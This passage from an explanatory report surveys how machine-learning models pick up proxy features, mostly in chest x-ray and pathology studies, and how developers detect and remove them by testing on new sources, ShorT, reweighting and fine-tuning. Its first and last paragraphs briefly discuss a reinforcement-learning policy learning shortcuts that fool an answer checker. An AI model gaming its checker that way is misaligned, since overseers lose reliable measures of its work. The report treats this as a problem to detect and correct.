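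Ignoring passes removes the direct reward for a shortcut that fools the checker, but it may not remove the shortcut. As failed answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely, including wrong answers that passed. In the "python" experiment, for example, a wrong answer containing the word would never count as a failure, so training would not penalize it.

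## How can a proxy be detected and removed?

Some methods for finding and removing a proxy need only the original dataset, while others need data from elsewhere, labels for the suspected feature, or control over data collection. The least demanding check is to hide the target and see how well a model can still predict the label. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies this check to reward models that score answers to questions about images, by training them on preference data with the images removed. These text-only models did well on held-out comparisons from the same dataset but poorly on comparisons from elsewhere, so the text contained a proxy. A training method designed to counter this proxy raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% across six tests on other data.

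This check shows that a dataset contains a proxy, but not that a model trained on the complete inputs relies on it. It also works only if the developer can separate the target from everything else. Deleting a picture is easy, but erasing a collapsed lung from an x-ray requires an image generator. Wang and colleagues instead compared patients whose histories made the finding about equally likely, a method that also needs no second dataset.

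### Testing on data from another route

A developer who has labeled data from a second source can test the finished model on that data. The test reveals a proxy only if the proxy predicts the label less well in the second source. Suppose Model A uses only signs of the disease and is right for 85% of patients everywhere. Model B also uses the scanner's style, and is right for 95% of patients when the style points to the correct diagnosis and 60% when it points to the wrong one.

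| Hospital | Share of patients whose scanner style fits the diagnosis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 85% | 91.5% |
| Second hospital, similar habits | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| Third hospital, style unrelated to illness | 50% | 85% | 77.5% |

A developer who tested only at the second hospital would choose Model B. Model A does better than Model B only where the style matches the diagnosis for fewer than about 71% of patients.

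Two datasets can share a proxy because the same habits shaped both, as with shoulder position in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 x-rays. They can also share labeling errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) includes label quality among the problems of the large public archives. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) explains how software that extracts labels from written reports can go wrong. A report on a follow-up scan may not repeat a finding the doctors already know about, and the software records it as absent. If two archives use such software, a model that has learned this error will score well on both.

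### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

Early large-scale tests on new data suggested that proxies did little harm. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many kinds of models on held-out data with their accuracy on data from another source. In most comparisons, the two accuracies fell almost on a straight line once rescaled. The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on a remake of the ImageNet image collection, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Models often did worse on the new data, but those that were more accurate on the held-out data were also more accurate on the new data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had found that, across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best methods designed for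 new sources.

Miller and colleagues found an exception when they tested models on images of lymph nodes from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight line is a fault in the benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which new data can reveal reliance on a proxy, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the line. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the correlation between proxy and label must reverse or become weak enough in the new data.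 In the invented example, the third hospital meets this condition but the second does not. Models that used the scanner's style would tend to do better at both of the first two hospitals, so comparing many models there would produce a rising line.

An average can also hide failures within one dataset. At the second hospital, Model B is wrong for 40% of the patients whose scanner style is misleading, compared with 15% for Model A. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups without knowing what the proxy was. They trained 1,800 models on four chest x-ray archives to recognize whether an x-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 x-rays from a fifth archive. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86. A search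 program then found a subset of 55,000 x-rays, 77% of the total, on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60.

The researchers used some models to choose the x-rays and others to measure the correlation, so the reversal is not specific to the models used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On the x-rays that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The largest subset they found with a reversed correlation covered about 40% of the lymph-node images from one hospital, but only 6% of a collection of drawings and sketches.

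This is good evidence that a correlation can be high on average yet fail for large groups, but weaker evidence that proxies are the cause. If the fifth archive's labels followed different rules, the models that had best learned the first four archives' rules would also do worse on the affected x-rays. The search cannot distinguish this explanation from proxies. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data, but a correlation of −0.60 shows only that models that are better on average tend to do worse on those data.

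The two sides partly answer different questions. The straight line helps a developer choose the model that will do best on average in a similar setting. A developer who wants to know whether a model relies on a proxy needs a setting where the proxy probably fails. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how people collect data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about their work, adds that researchers should avoid averaging results across datasets. The new data also need labels, because *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for estimating accuracy on unlabeled data failed when strong proxies defined the groups in a dataset.

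### Varying how strongly a model encodes a feature

A developer who suspects that a model uses a particular feature as a proxy can test for this directly. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) introduced a method, ShorT, in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. It varies how much information about the feature a model's representation contains and checks whether the model's errors change too. They tried it on age, a difficult case because age can be a legitimate clue to disease.

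The researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in the NIH chest x-rays. Each network had a shared part that produced the representation, one output for effusion and another for age. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the shared part by a chosen factor. A positive factor made age easier to predict from the representation, and a negative factor made it harder. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125.

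A simple predictor of age, trained on each frozen representation, measured how much that representation revealed about age. With an ordinary effusion network, the predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time. The effusion network had therefore learned something about age without being trained to.

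The researchers then estimated how much the odds of a positive result changed with each year of age, separately for patients with and without effusion. The average size of these two changes measures how much the network's errors depend on age. If a network uses age as a proxy, reducing the age information in its representation should reduce this dependence.

They repeated the experiment on two altered datasets. To strengthen the link between age and effusion, they preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. To remove the link, they dropped patients until the ages of the two groups roughly matched. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and how much the network's mistakes depended on age. A negative value means that the mistakes of networks that revealed less about age also tended to depend less on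 age.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUC for effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Link removed | About zero | 0.883 | 0.12, not significant |

The test gave a strong signal where the researchers had created a proxy and none where they had removed it, as it should. The AUC was highest in the data with the strengthened link, because age helped to predict the label there. In those data, the networks that revealed the least about age depended on it about half as much, and their AUC was only slightly lower.

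The experiment also shows why predicting an attribute from a representation doesn't prove that the model uses it. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which age could be predicted with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on the balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on the data with the strengthened link. A representation can contain information to which the final output gives no weight, so networks that encode age about equally well can use it very differently.

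Errors that vary with age do not prove that a model uses age as a proxy. One model for skin conditions used data in which patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Age could be predicted from the model's internal representation, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Yet varying the age information in the representation had no significant effect on this difference. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may have contained too few of them.

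These verdicts rest on similar correlations, however. The correlation for acne was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that the researchers counted as evidence of a proxy in the original x-ray data. They note that ShorT tests whether a shortcut is present and does not measure how large its effect is. It also requires dozens of retrained models, and because it needs labels for the suspected feature, it cannot find a proxy that nobody has suspected.

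### Reweighting with known inclusion rates

Once a developer has found a proxy, they can change the mix of training examples so that the proxy no longer predicts the label. If they know how likely each case was to enter the dataset, they can weight each example by the inverse of that probability. In the earlier hospital archive example, this restores the proportions of the original 10,000 patients.

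| | Scans in the archive | Share archived | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, portable | 180 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 200 |
| Ill, fixed | 400 | 0.5 | 2 | 800 |
| Healthy, portable | 180 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Healthy, fixed | 1,800 | 0.25 | 4 | 7,200 |

In the weighted data, 10% of the patients scanned on each machine are ill. If the rates reflect everything that affected selection, the weights also remove false links between illness and features nobody has thought of.

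Resampling can remove the link between a feature and the target even when rates are unknown, but only if the developer has identified the feature. For example, discarding 140 of the 180 portable scans of ill patients would leave 18% of patients ill in both machine groups. This approach assumes that illness and machine type are unrelated outside the archive, and the overall rate of illness in the remaining data would still be too high.

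Resampling has one advantage over inclusion weights, which correct only for selection. If technicians take the portable machine mainly to ill patients, the style of its scans predicts illness even when the hospital archives every scan. Every weight is then 1, so weighting leaves that link in place, but resampling can break it.

Large weights make the results less precise. For estimating an average, the 360 weighted portable scans give only about as much precision as 220 equally weighted ones. A large network may also memorize the few examples that contradict the proxy instead of learning the target, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes. Correction can also be less effective when there is little training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested correction methods on colored digits and compared them with a model trained on gray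 images, which could not use color. With 500 training images, the best correction reached 74.5% accuracy on new data, compared with 82.0% for the gray-image model. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91.5% and 93.0%.

Reweighting and resampling both fail completely when the dataset lacks some combination of label and feature. For example, if staff had never archived portable scans of healthy patients, no weight could supply them. Resampling worked for Brown and colleagues because their data included older and younger patients both with and without effusion. It could not have repaired the first COVID-19 collections, whose positive and negative cases came from separate sources.

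The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tissue images, has a milder form of the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that each source code in the atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A developer therefore cannot balance cancer types within a code. Grouping the codes by institution would help only for institutions that contributed several types of cancer.

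### Fine-tuning models to ignore the source

Developers can also train a model to produce similar representations for data from different sources. This can fail if training only makes the sources' representations similar overall. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that such methods often align a proxy, such as the background, instead of the target. In its tests, some of these methods did worse than ordinary training.

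A safer approach uses images of the same tissue from different laboratories or scanners, because the biology stays nearly constant while the source changes. Tie training applies the same idea to equally good answers. The contrastive fine-tuning study used a public dataset of 46 human tissue types, each imaged with every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. For each patch of tissue, the model had to find the same location among 900 patches that all shared another stain and scanner. Since all 900 looked alike in style, the model could identify the right one only by its tissue.

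The researchers applied this method to seven pathology foundation models, and the robustness index rose for all of them, by 0.05 to 0.37. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same benchmark to decide when to stop training. But every model also improved in average performance on 38 cancer-classification tasks, which the researchers didn't use to make that decision.

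Some results got worse. On images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the share of a patch's nearest neighbors with the same diagnosis fell by 1 to 3 percentage points for every model. Several models also became worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be right. But average accuracy in classifying patches changed by no more than half a percentage point across the three collections in the robustness benchmark.

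*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the model Phikon-v2 grouped lymph-node images by medical center rather than by whether they contained cancer. Afterward, it grouped them mainly by cancer, even though none of those centers had supplied fine-tuning images. Average performance across 63 slide-level tasks improved for all ten models.

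The overall averages support Filiot and colleagues' description of this as improvement with no observed trade-off, but some individual results got worse. H0-mini became worse at classifying small patches of tissue, with one standard measure falling from 83.5% to 82.4%. GenBio-PathFM became very slightly worse at predicting gene activity. UNI2-h improved on average, but its AUC for predicting HER2 status, a marker used in choosing breast-cancer treatment, fell from 0.67 to 0.64. As of September 2026, the paper did not describe the fine-tuning method, so other researchers could not reproduce it.

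Both studies show that developers can greatly weaken a center's signature while giving up little, but they do not establish how much safer the resulting diagnoses are. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a model performs a particular medical task on data from a new source. Training on matched images also teaches a model to ignore only the differences between those images, so it would not correct a link between diagnosis and the kinds of patients that doctors refer to each hospital.

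### Changing how people collect the data

Better study design can prevent some proxies. Consecutive enrollment includes every eligible patient in order of arrival, so selection within the eligible group cannot create a false link between the target and any feature, even one nobody has considered. Enrolling patients when they first report symptoms, before treatment, would also keep chest drains out of most images.

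Giving every patient the same reference standard prevents the errors that arise when who gets a trustworthy diagnosis depends on the index test. Where that would be dangerous or too expensive, researchers can verify a random share of the patients who would otherwise go unverified, then apply the Begg–Greenes correction. Recording why each patient entered the study also lets developers calculate weights or give the model those reasons as inputs.

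Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend similar safeguards, including explicit inclusion criteria, documentation of how the data were collected, and further tests on groups recruited differently. They also give a reason not to rely on size alone. Across hundreds of studies that used brain scans to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and its early stages, those with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. They suggest that larger studies are closer to real conditions.

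Study design has limits too. Enrolling consecutive patients at a specialist hospital still samples only that hospital's patients, and it doesn't stop technicians from using the portable machine for the sickest people. Collecting new data is also slow, whereas a developer can fine-tune an existing model in a few hundred training steps. But repairs made after data collection usually require knowing either the proxy or the inclusion rates, while good design can prevent false links without that knowledge.

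### What is feasible for web text and reinforcement learning?

This report infers how these methods apply to general models from the way developers train them. Nobody knows the chance that a given fact or person ends up on a web page, so there is no simple way to correct the false link between birth year and gender in Wikipedia by reweighting the data. Consecutive enrollment has no equivalent for web text, because nobody can list everything that people might have written.

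Developers do control their own filters, however. When a filter drops every page below a quality score, no weighting of the remaining pages can represent the dropped ones. If the developer kept a random 5% of the rejected pages and gave each a weight of 20, the training data would again represent the unfiltered collection. That would also bring back the spam the filter was meant to remove, so it would be more practical to use the random sample to measure which topics, dialects and styles the filter removes.

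Fine-tuning data are easier to repair because developers usually know which dataset each example came from. They can write examples of the missing combinations, such as formally worded requests that do not call for code. ShorT needs many versions of a model, so it would take too much compute for pretraining, but it could work for a short fine-tuning stage.

Testing on data collected in a different way is harder for models trained on web data, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on the subsets they had selected, accuracy on the subsets correlated positively with accuracy on the original data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn that this is not evidence of robustness, because the models may have trained on both sets of images or on neither.

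In reinforcement learning, developers can sometimes calculate inclusion rates. In the earlier example of a difficulty filter, problems that fit the rule of thumb had a 98% chance of passing and the others had an 8% chance, so weights of about 1 and 13 would restore the original mix. But pass rates near zero are hard to measure, and tasks that the policy never solves have no chance of passing the filter. In games and other simulations, developers can instead generate the missing cases, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

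Weights are less useful for correcting errors in the rewards, because the policy's answers change during training. Developers could regularly send a random sample of answers, including ones the usual checker accepted, to a slower, more reliable checker. Because the sample is random, it would give a fair estimate of the current error rate, but a small sample could easily miss a rare trick that the policy has just begun to learn.
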